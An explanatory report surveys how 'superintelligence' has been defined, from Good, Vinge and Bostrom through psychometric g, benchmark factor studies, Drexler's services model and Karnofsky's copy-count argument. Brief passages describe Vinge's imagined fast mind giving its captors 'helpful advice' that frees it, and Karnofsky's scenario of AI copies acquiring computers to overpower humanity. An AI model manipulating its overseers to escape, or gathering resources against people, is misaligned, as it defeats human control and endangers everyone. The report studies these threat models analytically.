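# What superintelligence means: one higher intelligence, many cooperating minds, or an open-ended term

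## What the word "superintelligence" has meant since 1965

People who write about superintelligence agree that it means intelligence far beyond the human level, and they usually imagine it in a machine. They disagree about whether it refers to one mind or a whole system of minds, which humans it has to surpass, and whether there is a definite threshold.

Suppose a company runs a million copies of an AI model, each working at human speed and about as able as a good human expert in any field. The company sets all of them to work on one problem, such as finding a treatment for a disease, and they exchange results as colleagues would. Is this superintelligence?

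On the *single-mind reading*, superintelligence is one mind whose general intelligence far exceeds any human's. The system of a million experts doesn't qualify, because none of its members is more than a good expert. On the *many-minds reading*, superintelligence is a system of many capable minds that together far exceed what humans achieve. The million experts may well qualify, depending on how well they work together. On the *open-ended reading*, superintelligence is a range above human ability that lacks a fixed threshold or an upper limit. Whether the system qualifies then matters less than how far it exceeds human results, and on which tasks.

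### From Good to Bostrom

The definition that later writers still quote is older than the current word. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British mathematician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". This definition compares a single machine with a single person. Good reasoned that because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. He expected the first such machine to be something like a brain, with vast artificial neural circuitry, and he gave much of the paper to a theory of how brain cells hold meaning and memory.

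In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge listed four ways in which greater-than-human intelligence might arise: computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent, large computer networks that "wake up" together with their users, computer interfaces so close that their users count as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human brain. Good's machine belongs to the first category. The second, in which the superhuman entity consists partly of ordinary people, is an early version of the many-minds reading.

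Vinge also separated two grades of superhuman mind. "Weak superhumanity" is a mind like ours that runs faster. He asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly, so that a year for the prisoner is about half a minute for them. Vinge had little doubt that, within a few years of his own time, the prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set him free. "Strong superhumanity" is a better kind of mind, though Vinge admitted that it was hard to say precisely what it would be like. He asked whether a thousand years of dog life, run at very high speed, would add up to one human insight. The comparison relies on intuition, and Vinge noted that a dog mind cleverly rewired before being sped up might be different. Many later writers disagree about whether enough speed, or enough copies, eventually amounts to a better kind of mind.

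Five years later, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) gave the word its most influential definition in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*: an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills. It could be, for example, a digital computer, an ensemble of networked computers or cultured brain tissue, and it need not be conscious. Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community because they are not intellects and because they do much worse than a single brain in many fields, such as holding a real-time conversation.

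The objection about conversation concerns breadth of ability, which better organisation might fix. Whether something is an intellect at all is a separate question about unity, and no level of performance can settle it. The million instances could probably meet the breadth requirement, since any one of them can hold a conversation. It is much harder to say whether they make up an intellect.

### Bostrom's three forms

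In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom kept the core of the definition: an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually every domain of interest. He then described three forms such an intellect could take, and *Superintelligence 5*, the notes of an online reading group on the book, summarises them.

*Speed superintelligence* does what a human mind does, only much faster. Bostrom's example is an emulation, a software copy of a human brain. Running at ten thousand times the speed of the original, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon, according to organism.earth's *All quotes from Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence*. Five hours at that speed would equal nearly six years of uninterrupted thought.

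*Collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller intellects. The EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence*, an encyclopedia entry based on Bostrom's book, adds the condition that the system's overall performance "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system" across many very general domains. Bostrom illustrated the idea with MegaEarth, an imaginary planet whose people are no cleverer than we are but far more numerous. If one person in ten billion is a Newton or an Einstein, MegaEarth has 700,000 of them alive at once, which implies a population of seven quadrillion. A collective improves when it gains members or organises them better, and it does best on work that can be divided into parts.

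*Quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and thinks better, so it can do intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot. Bostrom compared it to the gap between humans and other animals, and to the gap between most people and those who lack one specific ability, such as recognising a simple tune, although the rest of their mind works normally. Perhaps all humans lack abilities of that sort without noticing. A participant in the reading group gave the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's example of a "codic cortex", a part of the mind that would grasp the behaviour of a computer program as directly as the visual system grasps a scene.

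One objection to separating speed from quality is that a human with enough paper and patience can carry out the steps of any computation, so a quality superintelligence might seem to be only a very fast human. Discussion in *Superintelligence 5* produced two answers. The first is that a gain in speed shortens every task by the same factor, while a gain in quality can suddenly make one particular problem much faster to solve, as when someone finds a better algorithm for it. The second, which seems stronger, is that a mind able to carry out any procedure may still never find the one it needs. A monkey with an immensely fast computer would know that it wants bananas, but not how to use the computer to get them.

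Bostrom thought the choice of form would eventually stop mattering. The forms differ in "direct reach", the tasks each can do as it stands, but they have the same "indirect reach" because each could in time build the others.

He also allowed that a loose collective of minds may at some point become one large mind, as its members share more information and share it faster. He thought the internet might serve as the backbone of a "loosely integrated collective superintelligence", or might come to house a "unified super-intellect". Vinge had gone further, expecting strongly superhuman beings to communicate at bandwidths far above speech and to copy and merge pieces of themselves, so that the size of a self would grow and shrink with the problem.

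Whether the million instances count as one mind or many therefore depends on how they are connected. If they send each other written reports, they resemble members of a profession. "One mind" becomes a fair description if they share one memory and pass their internal states to each other directly, even though no single part is more intelligent than before. Vinge thought the bandwidth of connection might one day be used to distinguish self from other, but he did not propose a threshold.

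### Each human, or all humans together

Many definitions require a system to outperform "all humans", and petitions and companies still use such phrases. This can mean that the system beats the best person in any given field, or that it beats all of humanity working together, with its universities, firms, libraries and division of labour.

Good's "any man however clever" and Bostrom's "best human brains" compare a superintelligence with the most capable individual humans. That standard is already demanding, since nobody is the world's best surgeon, novelist and mathematician at once. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) instead compare it with all of humanity, describing systems whose capabilities "far surpass those of biological humanity as a whole". Bostrom's book allows for both comparisons. *Superintelligence 6*, the reading group's notes on the following chapter, describes his curve of machine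 intelligence as passing human level first, then the level at which a single system is as capable as all of civilization, and then "strong superintelligence".

In most fields the second standard is higher, because humanity as a whole can usually do at least as well as its best member by giving that person the job. But being an organisation doesn't always help. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of someone stealing chewing gum from a Target store. The company responds through an employee, no faster than any individual would. The organisation used its intelligence months or years earlier, when it designed the procedures.

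The gap between the two standards affects Good's argument as well as his wording. He reasoned that a machine superior to any man at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. But people design machines in teams. Bostrom estimated that about 400 engineers worked on a new chip in the late 1990s. A machine that could do only one job at a time could do each engineer's job better than that engineer and still fall behind the team. It might make up the difference if it were "far" better, as Good specified, or if it were fast or could be copied, but then part of the result he attributes to superior intelligence would come from these instead.

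One participant in the reading group pointed out that humanity is already superintelligent if groups count and a superintelligence only has to outperform each individual human. Bostrom avoided this result in 1998 by defining superintelligence as an intellect, which excluded groups. In 2014 he included groups but required them to outperform "any current cognitive system", a category that includes today's corporations and today's science. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* accordingly calls corporations superintelligent only in a limited sense, as strong examples of collective intelligence that fall well short of what Bostrom meant.

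Another comment in *Superintelligence 5* noted that the new standard has the drawback of changing over time. Organisations have been improving for centuries, so a standard tied to whatever exists at the time will be different in fifty years. The standard also depends on the kind of candidate, since a single machine has to outperform people while a collective has to outperform institutions. It is therefore hard to see why meeting it should matter in the same way in both cases.

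### A trait of a mind, or success at reaching goals

These disputes rest on an older one about what intelligence is. *Machine learning futures 6* (2016), an essay on Bostrom's book, notes that he does not define intelligence and itself defines it as the use of information to make decisions that save energy in pursuit of a given task.

Most definitions of intelligence fall into two groups. In the first, intelligence is a trait of a mind that explains why the same person does well at many different tasks, roughly as fitness explains why someone both runs and swims well. On this view, a test score is evidence of the trait but can mislead. In the second, intelligence is success at reaching goals, and anything that reliably produces that success counts towards it.

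In 1993, Vinge guessed that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test in existence. Someone who thinks of intelligence as a trait will say that the computer has not made its user any cleverer, so the test no longer measures the user. Vinge instead considered every improvement in our access to information to be, in some sense, an increase over natural intelligence.

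Opinion divides in the same way over whether a million instances of a mind are more intelligent than one. If intelligence is a trait of a mind, copying the mind does not increase it. But if intelligence is success at reaching goals, a million cooperating experts have more of it than one expert, provided they get more done. A reader of Bostrom's book made the corresponding claim about institutions, writing that Wal-Mart and South Korea have more generality and more power to achieve their aims than any living human. Under the energy-saving definition in *Machine learning futures 6*, a million experts who use a million times the energy to reach the same answer a little sooner would not obviously be more intelligent than one.

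Both usages are reasonable, but switching from one to the other partway through an argument can lead to mistakes, such as showing that a system gets remarkable results and then assuming that it must contain a mind of great depth.

### Finishing order, temperature and length

Good wrote "far surpass" and Bostrom wrote "much smarter". Vinge imagined a servant with "1000 times your capabilities in every way". These phrases make more or less sense depending on what kind of scale intelligence can be measured on.

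An *ordinal scale* gives only order. The finishing order of a race shows who beat whom, but not whether the winner was ahead by a second or an hour. An *interval scale* also has equal steps. In Celsius, the step from 10 to 20 degrees is the same size as the step from 20 to 30. But zero Celsius is only the freezing point of water, so 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. In Fahrenheit the same two temperatures are 68 and 50, and 68 is not twice 50. A *ratio scale* adds a true zero. Two metres is twice one metre, and it stays twice as long in feet or inches.

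"Smarter than any human" needs only an ordinal scale. "Much smarter" needs some way to compare the sizes of gaps, which an interval scale provides. Describing a servant as a thousand times more capable, as Vinge does, needs a ratio scale, where zero means no capability.

Bostrom's speed and collective forms of superintelligence each have an input that can be measured in numbers, namely the speed of thinking and the number of members. But the results need not grow in proportion to these inputs. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. One person running at ten times normal speed finds it ten times as fast, while ten people searching in parallel find it only a bit faster than one. Quality has no unit even for its input, and according to the same notes it is "not obvious how to multiply qualitative intelligence by a particular factor".

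## Superintelligence as one mind with far higher general intelligence

People who hold the single-mind reading tend to speak of intelligence as a quantity, like height, of which a machine could have much more. Erler and Müller (2025) write in *AI AS IA* that superintelligence is typically explained this way, as general human intelligence with "super" meaning more of the same. This explanation makes sense only if there is a general ability to have more of. A person who is good at arithmetic, remembering faces and planning a journey might have one ability that helps with all three, or several separate abilities and some luck. The main evidence for a single ability comes from mental testing and is more than a century old.

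### Spearman's general factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on other kinds, even when the tests seem to have little in common. A *correlation* measures this tendency. It is 1 if two sets of scores rise and fall in exact step, and 0 if there is no such tendency. The average correlation across a wide range of mental tests is about 0.45 to 0.50, according to *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023). Psychologists call this pattern of positive correlations the *positive manifold*.

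Spearman proposed that every test score has two parts. One part comes from a general ability, *g*, that all the tests draw on. The other comes from whatever is peculiar to that test, plus chance. If scores and g are both put on a standard scale, the model is:

score = loading × g + specific part

A test's loading measures how strongly the test depends on g. If the specific parts of the tests are unrelated to g and to each other, two tests can correlate only because both depend on g, and their correlation equals the product of their loadings.

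Suppose a vocabulary test has a loading of 0.9, an arithmetic test 0.8 and a puzzle test 0.7. Vocabulary and arithmetic then correlate at 0.72, vocabulary and puzzles at 0.63, and arithmetic and puzzles at 0.56. A psychologist starts with the correlations and has to work back to the loadings. Multiplying 0.72 by 0.63 and dividing by 0.56 gives 0.81, which is the square of the vocabulary loading.

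Such a model can nearly always be made to fit three tests, so a fit proves little, but it can fail to fit four. Suppose we add a memory test with a loading of 0.6. The model predicts that it will correlate with vocabulary, arithmetic and puzzles at 0.54, 0.48 and 0.42. It also predicts that if we split the four tests into two pairs and multiply the pairs' correlations, we will get the same product however we split them. Pairing vocabulary with arithmetic and puzzles with memory gives 0.72 × 0.42, or about 0.30. Pairing vocabulary with puzzles and arithmetic with memory gives 0.63 × 0.48, which is the same number. Real scores didn't have to follow this pattern, and when they came close, Spearman took it as evidence for one general factor. The fit is only approximate. Two verbal tests, for example, usually correlate more than g alone predicts, so later psychologists placed broad abilities such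 as reasoning and acquired knowledge between g and the individual tests.

Researchers now often use a related method, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures as much as possible of the *variance*, the spread of scores among the people tested. Ilić and Gignac say that a general factor captures 40 to 50% of the variance in humans. One number per person therefore summarises nearly half of the differences in scores across a set of tests.

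Some findings suggest that this number reflects more than the choice of tests. Krakauer (2026) recounts in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that general factors taken from independently built sets of tests correlate above 0.95, and that g predicts job performance, education and health. Researchers have also reported general factors in mice, dogs and orangutans. If one ability lies behind so much of what people and animals can do, a machine with far more of it should be better at almost everything.

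### From the village idiot to Einstein

Intelligence tests rank humans against each other, and their scores may not be meaningful above the level of the best human. People who think of superintelligence as a single mind instead compare species to argue that a mind could be far more intelligent than ours.

The best-known version of this view is in Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *My Childhood Role Model* (2008). In everyday life, intelligence seems to range from the village idiot to Einstein, because we deal only with minds in that range. Yudkowsky drew a longer line, with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left end and the last two almost touching. Einstein and the village idiot have the same brain parts and perhaps some minor genetic differences, which Yudkowsky compared to "engine tweaks", and a chimpanzee couldn't tell them apart. When the cognitive scientist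 Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram in 2006, he said it seemed wrong to him and that Einstein should be far off to the right.

Yudkowsky also argued that the human brain is badly suited to science. It evolved for hunting and for arguing over how to share meat, and people need their full concentration to multiply two three-digit numbers. Einstein did physics with such a brain, so it would be odd if he had come near the limit of what a mind can do. Bostrom makes a similar point in *Superintelligence*, where he calls humans "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization" and says we filled that niche because we got there first.

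The comparison with chimpanzees also suggests that a small change can produce a much better mind. Bostrom notes that relatively minor changes in brain size and organisation since our last common ancestor with the great apes led to a great leap in ability. Part of that leap came from human society, which accumulates knowledge over generations. But chimpanzees can't learn from books, so a difference between individual brains had to come first. If a modest change in design made that leap possible, another might lead to a similar one.

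These two arguments fit together less well than they seem to. Yudkowsky infers that Einstein is only slightly above the village idiot because their brains are so alike. But if minor changes to a brain can cause a large increase in ability, similar brains may differ greatly in what they can do, and Hofstadter could be right.

Some evidence from computer games supports Hofstadter's view. If the human range were tiny, improving programs should pass through it quickly. In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (Slate Star Codex, 2017), the blogger Scott Alexander says he found Yudkowsky's argument convincing until he saw data that the researcher Katja Grace had collected. Chess programs took about fifty years to get from the level of the worst human players to that of the best. Go programs improved gradually before making a big leap at the end.

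Grace's explanation is that harmful mutations keep appearing in the human population. Breaking a random part of a machine can make it much worse, but that isn't evidence of how hard it would be to design a better one. Alexander considered whether chess might use so little of the brain's capacity that weak players are nearly as bad as possible. He also considered whether a program might be far better than humans at some parts of a task and far worse at others, and so average out at a human level for a long time. He ended up taking seriously the idea that the human range really is immense, because humans are so far beyond other animals that a person can be much worse than Einstein and still better than a chimpanzee.

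Alexander tried to check this with the encephalization quotient, a measure of brain size relative to body size, which is about 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for humans. The gap between chimpanzees and humans is larger than the gap between mice and chimpanzees by subtraction (5 versus 2), but smaller by ratio (3 versus 5). Without a reason to prefer one kind of scale, the claim that Einstein is close to the village idiot has no definite meaning.

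The single-mind reading can hold even if the human range is wide. A wide range would mean that evolution increased intelligence enormously in a short time, and Alexander pointed out that intelligence might then be easy to increase further, just as a hydrogen bomb is hard to invent but easy to make bigger. The reading requires that intelligence greater than Einstein's be possible, and the width of the human range below him doesn't settle whether it is.

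### Problems that do not come apart

A defender of the single-mind reading also has to explain why a better mind matters when one could have more minds instead. Bostrom answers that some problems can't be divided among many minds.

Many people can share the work of factoring a very large number, because each can try different candidates and anyone who finds a factor can prove it by multiplication. Bostrom has in mind problems that can't be solved piece by piece, because many parts depend on each other and no step can be checked separately. Solving them may require a new way of representing the problem that is too deep or complicated for any human to discover or use. He suggests that some artistic creation, strategic thinking and scientific breakthroughs may be like this. He also speculates that philosophy has made slow progress because the human brain is unsuited to it, in which case our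 most celebrated philosophers would be like dogs walking on their hind legs, just barely able to do it.

The million expert instances working on a disease might need to see how forty biological processes affect each other at once to find a treatment. If no expert can keep more than ten in mind, adding more experts like them won't produce one who can. They might still find the treatment with diagrams, software or a clever division of the problem, and this report later discusses how far such methods can replace a better mind.

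Bostrom concedes that we can't clearly see which problems are of this kind, which weakens the argument. Slow progress in philosophy could equally mean that the questions are confused or that evidence is missing. The comparison with chimpanzees is again the better support. No number of chimpanzees, however well organised, seems likely to produce a proof in geometry, which suggests that for at least some minds, greater numbers can't make up for a lack of depth.

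### A general factor in AI models

Researchers find a pattern in language models similar to the general factor in animal brains when they treat each model as a test-taker and each *benchmark*, a standard set of problems for AI, as a test. This is some reason to think the human evidence is relevant to machines.

Ilić and Gignac took scores from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. They removed models that were too alike and kept 591, with scores on 12 tests of reasoning, knowledge, reading and mathematics. Scores on the different tests correlated positively with one another, and a general factor captured about 66% of the variance. Models with more parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, scored higher on the factor, with diminishing returns.

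They avoided calling this factor AGI because most people use that term for a level of ability, while general intelligence in the statistical sense shows up in weak and strong test-takers alike. They also thought the models might be showing achievement, meaning learned knowledge and skill, more than intelligence.

Newer models show the same pattern. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) analysed benchmarks created since 2023 and found that one component explained about half of the variance in scores. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single factor explained 75% across 156 models and 10 benchmarks. Krakauer found 90%, though with only 19 models and 5 tests.

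| Analysis | Test-takers | Tests | Variance captured by the general factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical human figure, from Ilić and Gignac | People | Various | 40–50% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models | 12 | 66% |
| Epoch AI | Models with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks since 2023 | About 50% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 models | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 models | 5 | 90% |

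These analyses don't show that models have a stronger general factor than people, because each used different tests and methods, and the models come from different years. If a school tested every child from age five to fifteen, reading, arithmetic and running speed would correlate strongly because older children do better at all three. Newer models likewise tend to do better across tests. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, and 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories such as mathematics and coding, but warned that a wide range of release dates raises such figures.

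Krakauer tried to correct for this by removing the trend over time from each benchmark. The general factor's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, so progress over time explains some but not most of the factor. The correction doesn't remove differences in size and training budget among models of the same date. A larger model may be better at everything because it has more general ability, or because its developer paid for more of every kind of training.

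The general factor may also be weakening. On four benchmarks, it explained 92% of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64% among those released from September 2024, when models trained to reason at length began to appear. The second figure is based on four models, and Krakauer says it can't establish a second factor statistically.

He also finds that once the general factor is removed, most of the remaining correlations between benchmarks are negative, averaging −0.24, which he interprets as hidden specialisation. The average is weak evidence for this, because when five tests count almost equally towards the general factor, what remains of their scores has to nearly cancel out, and this alone produces an average of about −0.25. The pairs that stay positively correlated are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlates with advanced science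 questions, and school arithmetic with writing code.

The *ADELE technical blog*, which covers methods for evaluating AI, contrasts the single factor that Ilić and Gignac found with the three found in an earlier study by Burnell and colleagues: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. It attributes such conflicting results partly to the choice of tests. Psychologists spent decades assembling tests that cover most of human intelligence, but nobody has assembled a comparable set for AI.

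### Differences between minds, or something inside one

One objection to all of this evidence is that g describes a group of test-takers, not any individual in it. If everyone on Earth had exactly the same abilities, no test would separate them, so there would be no correlations and no g, although everyone could still talk, count and make plans.

Krakauer distinguishes "psychometric g", the statistical pattern, from "psychological g", a real capacity that causes it. Only the pattern is well established. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that it can arise without such a capacity. If the mind contains many small, independent elements and each test uses a large sample of them, any two tests will share some elements, so their scores will correlate even though no element is general. Another theory holds that separate abilities help each other grow during childhood. On these views, g summarises test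 scores but doesn't cause them, just as a stock market index summarises share prices without causing them.

Someone who holds the single-mind reading can accept this and keep the conclusion. If Thomson was right, a machine with far more of the small elements would still outperform people on nearly every test. The comparison with chimpanzees doesn't rely on g either. Almost every human can learn a language, so that ability contributes little to the differences between humans, yet it is a large part of what separates us from chimpanzees. In *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares grant that animal intelligence isn't a single quantity but reply that humans still "blow chimpanzees out of the water".

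If g is only a summary, we have no reason to expect that improving one ability will improve the rest. Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well models do on unrelated tasks, so a developer who raises it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and models improve at many things together only because developers work on all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

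Epoch AI leans slightly towards the contingent world. Besides the general component, it found a weaker one that it named "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models scored highest on it. These models were good at long computer tasks but less good at vision and advanced mathematics, which fits Anthropic's focus on coding. Epoch AI sees stronger evidence in developers' heavy spending on specialised training data, which would be less necessary if one ability determined performance on every task. Even this evidence is inconclusive, because specialised training might also improve performance on other tasks.

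Bostrom defines superintelligence by performance, so his definition is compatible with either world. But *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* argues that his book uses three different conceptions of intelligence, including the ability to do most human cognitive tasks and a quantity measurable along a single dimension. The reply about chimpanzees supports the first much better than the second.

### Uneven abilities

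The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that minds can't be ranked on a single scale of intelligence. They treat intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are very many possible goals and environments, and there is no correct way to divide them into types or decide how much each type counts. Two equally reasonable scoring systems might therefore rank the same model and human in opposite orders.

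They expect AI to remain "strange": superhuman at some things, worse than people at others, and prone to mistakes that few humans would make, such as confusing a strawberry with a toy poodle. They don't think such a mistake proves that a system lacks general intelligence, since humans fall for optical illusions. They also don't think a high IQ score proves that a system has general intelligence. In people, skill at IQ-test puzzles may go along with other abilities, but that doesn't show the same is true of AI.

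Yudkowsky and Soares answer a similar objection in *Doesn’t intelligence consist of multiple skills?*, also from the supplement to their book. They argue that two siblings may be hard to compare if each is better at one thing, but if one is better at one thing and the other at two thousand, it "starts to seem a little silly" to insist that they are equal.

This reply is sound in the extreme case, since a system that beats a person at every task comes out ahead however the tasks are weighted. Once there are exceptions, someone has to decide whether "understanding what is happening in a room" is one skill or a thousand. Bostrom's phrase "virtually all domains" leaves this open. Even a system that wins at every task wins by different margins, so "far higher" still needs a measure. Epoch AI's own index combines dozens of benchmarks into one score, but that score isn't a neutral measure. *General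 capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that the size of the index's steps depends on modelling assumptions, as it does for IQ.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel also predict that people will keep some advantages for as long as AI is built differently from a brain. This argument seems weaker. A different design is a good reason to expect different strengths and weaknesses, but even a very uneven system can be above the human level in its weakest ability. We can't tell from the argument about measurement whether AI's weakest abilities will improve that much.

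### Having skills, or acquiring them

Another objection is that a long list of skills is the wrong thing to look for. According to Krakauer's summary, the AI researcher François Chollet argued in 2019 that benchmarks measure skill, and that with enough data a developer can train a system to be skilled without giving it any general ability to reason. A student who has memorised the answers to ten thousand exam questions may outscore one who can work out the answers to new questions. Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires skills that it wasn't prepared for. In 2026 Judah Goldfeder, Yann LeCun and co-authors rejected generality as the target and proposed "superhuman adaptable intelligence" instead.

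Defenders of the single-mind reading can largely agree with Chollet. In *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares guess that GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, was still less general at reasoning than a human child. It could recite from more textbooks, but it had plausibly memorised many shallow patterns where a child uses deeper ones. The ability to learn almost any new skill quickly is also a good candidate for the intended meaning of "general intelligence". On this view, Chollet's objection is a reason to doubt the tests, but not the idea of a far better mind.

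The definition of general intelligence affects which systems count as superintelligent. Suppose a developer trained a model on every existing profession, at great expense, until it outperformed every human in each one, but had to spend as much again for each new profession. The model would meet Bostrom's definition, which concerns only performance. By Chollet's measure, it might be less intelligent than a teenager, who can learn to drive in a few dozen hours. The general factor in benchmark scores wouldn't distinguish this model from a fast learner, because both would score highly on everything in the test.

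## Superintelligence as many capable minds working together

No single person could design and build an airliner, but thousands of people do it together, each understanding only a small part of the aircraft. On the many-minds reading, superintelligence could arise in the same way. The system as a whole could be superhuman even if no member were cleverer than a good human expert.

The case for this reading starts with human history, in which people have become far more capable by recording what they learn and dividing up their work, though their brains have changed slowly. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out that Einstein could not have derived general relativity if he had needed to farm or hunt for his food, even with every earlier physics text at hand.

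AI systems might take both methods much further. Genewein and colleagues imagine millions or billions of copies of an *AGI* (artificial general intelligence, a system about as capable as a human across most cognitive tasks), each running orders of magnitude faster as computers improve. They find it "hard to argue" that this would fall short of superintelligence, even if every copy stayed at the human level. Their example combines speed with numbers, so someone could accept it and still doubt that numbers alone would be enough.

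### Services instead of minds

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer K. Eric Drexler (2019) describes AI by the services it provides, such as translating a text, recognising an image or planning a car's route. Simple services can combine into complex ones, and some services only coordinate others. Drexler thinks it is a mistake to picture superintelligence as a mind at all.

Drexler calls his model *comprehensive AI services*. Its generality comes from services that develop new services. If a hospital wanted software to predict which patients will react badly to a drug, and none existed, development services would interpret the request, ask the hospital to clarify it, suggest designs, build and test one, and monitor it in use. The system as a whole can therefore come to do almost any task, even if no single part can do them all.

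He also argues that such a system would reach a superintelligent level. If advances in AI gradually automate all human tasks, they will automate the tasks that make up AI research, and better AI will then speed up the research that produces better AI. This is Good's intelligence explosion, except that the improvement takes place across a whole research industry instead of within a single ultraintelligent machine that redesigns itself.

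Translation is Drexler's main example of how a system can be highly capable without being a general agent. A translation system might improve if it knew more chemistry, history and psychology than any person does, but it would still only turn one text into another.

Since a service needn't be a mind, Drexler's model is a borderline case of the many-minds reading. Its great strength is that it separates being able to get any task done from being an agent that can do any task, which the single-mind reading combines. A client may find the two hard to tell apart. Drexler more or less accepts this, since he claims that his services could do everything useful that a self-improving general agent could do.

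AI systems have developed only partly as Drexler expected. He thought broad ability would come from many specialised products. Genewein and colleagues observe that specialisation in today's groups of AI agents is often superficial, because developers give copies of one general model different instructions. Most of the gain comes from the copies working in parallel. Such a group still provides services, but its parts look much more like general minds than the products Drexler described.

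### Several hundred million ordinary experts

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues from numbers alone in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes. He imagines an AI that can do anything a person working remotely from a computer can do, but nothing more, and asks how many copies its developer could run.

How many copies of a model could run depends on how much more computing power it takes to train the model than to run it. Karnofsky, drawing on a forecasting report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, supposes that training takes 10<sup>30</sup> arithmetic operations and that running one copy takes 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second. The computing power used for training could therefore run one copy for 10<sup>16</sup> seconds, or about 300 million years, which is equivalent to running about 300 million copies for a year each.

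That is over a thousand times the staff of Google, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky treats it as a starting point, because the copies could earn money to rent more computers and look for ways to run more copies on each one. He compares the result to a huge and fast-growing population of skilled humans on another planet who are trying to bring down our civilisation using only the internet. Most people would find that alarming even without knowing whether any of them was a genius.

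The estimate is sensitive to its inputs. If a human-level model needed a hundred times as much computing power as he supposes, the same computers would support three million copies, about the population of a large city.

Karnofsky reserves the word "superintelligent" for abilities vastly beyond those of humans, so he doesn't apply it to these systems, but he argues that they could be dangerous anyway. Someone could accept his whole argument and still think superintelligence means a single mind. But if a group of human-level minds could overpower all of humanity, it is hard to see why a definition meant to pick out the most powerful AI systems should exclude that group.

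*Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, by a self-described non-specialist, calls Karnofsky's conclusion plausible but expresses doubt that it depends on such large numbers of copies. If a much smaller group would be enough, the copies' speed, coordination or access to computer systems may explain more of their power than their numbers do.

According to 80,000 Hours, which interviewed Karnofsky, tens or hundreds of billions of human-level machines could account for a majority of the world's thought. The amount of thinking doesn't determine how much it achieves. A million people who each solve the same crossword do a million times as much thinking as one person, but they produce the same solution.

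### A country of geniuses

The best-known description of superintelligence as many minds is "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", from *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei used the phrase to describe what he called "powerful AI", but the legal scholar Noam Kolt, in *Superintelligence and Law* (2026), applies it to superintelligence.

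Amodei defines powerful AI as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. It can use a computer as a remote worker does and work for days or weeks without help. It takes in information and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The computers used to train it can run millions of copies, which can work separately or collaborate as people do. Amodei repeats this definition in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026).

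This picture combines all three of Bostrom's forms, since each instance thinks better than nearly any human, thinks faster, and works alongside millions of others. It is therefore poor evidence for the many-minds reading alone. A single instance would still be a very fast genius, and if every instance had only ordinary expert ability, the picture would match Karnofsky's population.

Amodei thinks the rate of major discoveries in biology could rise tenfold or more if there were many more talented and creative researchers. He estimates that about one such discovery a year, usually of a new tool or technique, drives more than half of the field's progress. One reason he expects more researchers to help is that a tiny number of scientists make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill more than luck. Many discoveries also came later than they could have. Biologists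 had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. And since most such discoveries don't depend on each other, many researchers could pursue them at once.

However, if the same few people keep making the discoveries, talent is scarcer than labour, and a million more average biologists might add little. Amodei's plan works because his AI instances are more capable than the average biologist.

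He also expects other limits on what intelligence can achieve, just as an air force short of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. Cells grow at their own speed, some data doesn't exist yet, and clinical trials take time. The million expert instances looking for a treatment could propose thousands of drugs by the end of the week and then wait years for results. A single great mind would face the same limits, so they aren't evidence for either reading.

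### Copying, remembering and learning together

A defender of the many-minds reading can reply to the problem of scarce talent by pointing to things digital minds can do that human teams can't, most importantly exact copying. Training a surgeon takes well over a decade, and when she retires the next one has to start almost from the beginning. A developer can copy an AI model's code together with its memory, so the copy starts with everything the original had learned. Genewein and colleagues describe training one instance as a specialist, making as many copies as there is demand for, and later halting them without losing anything.

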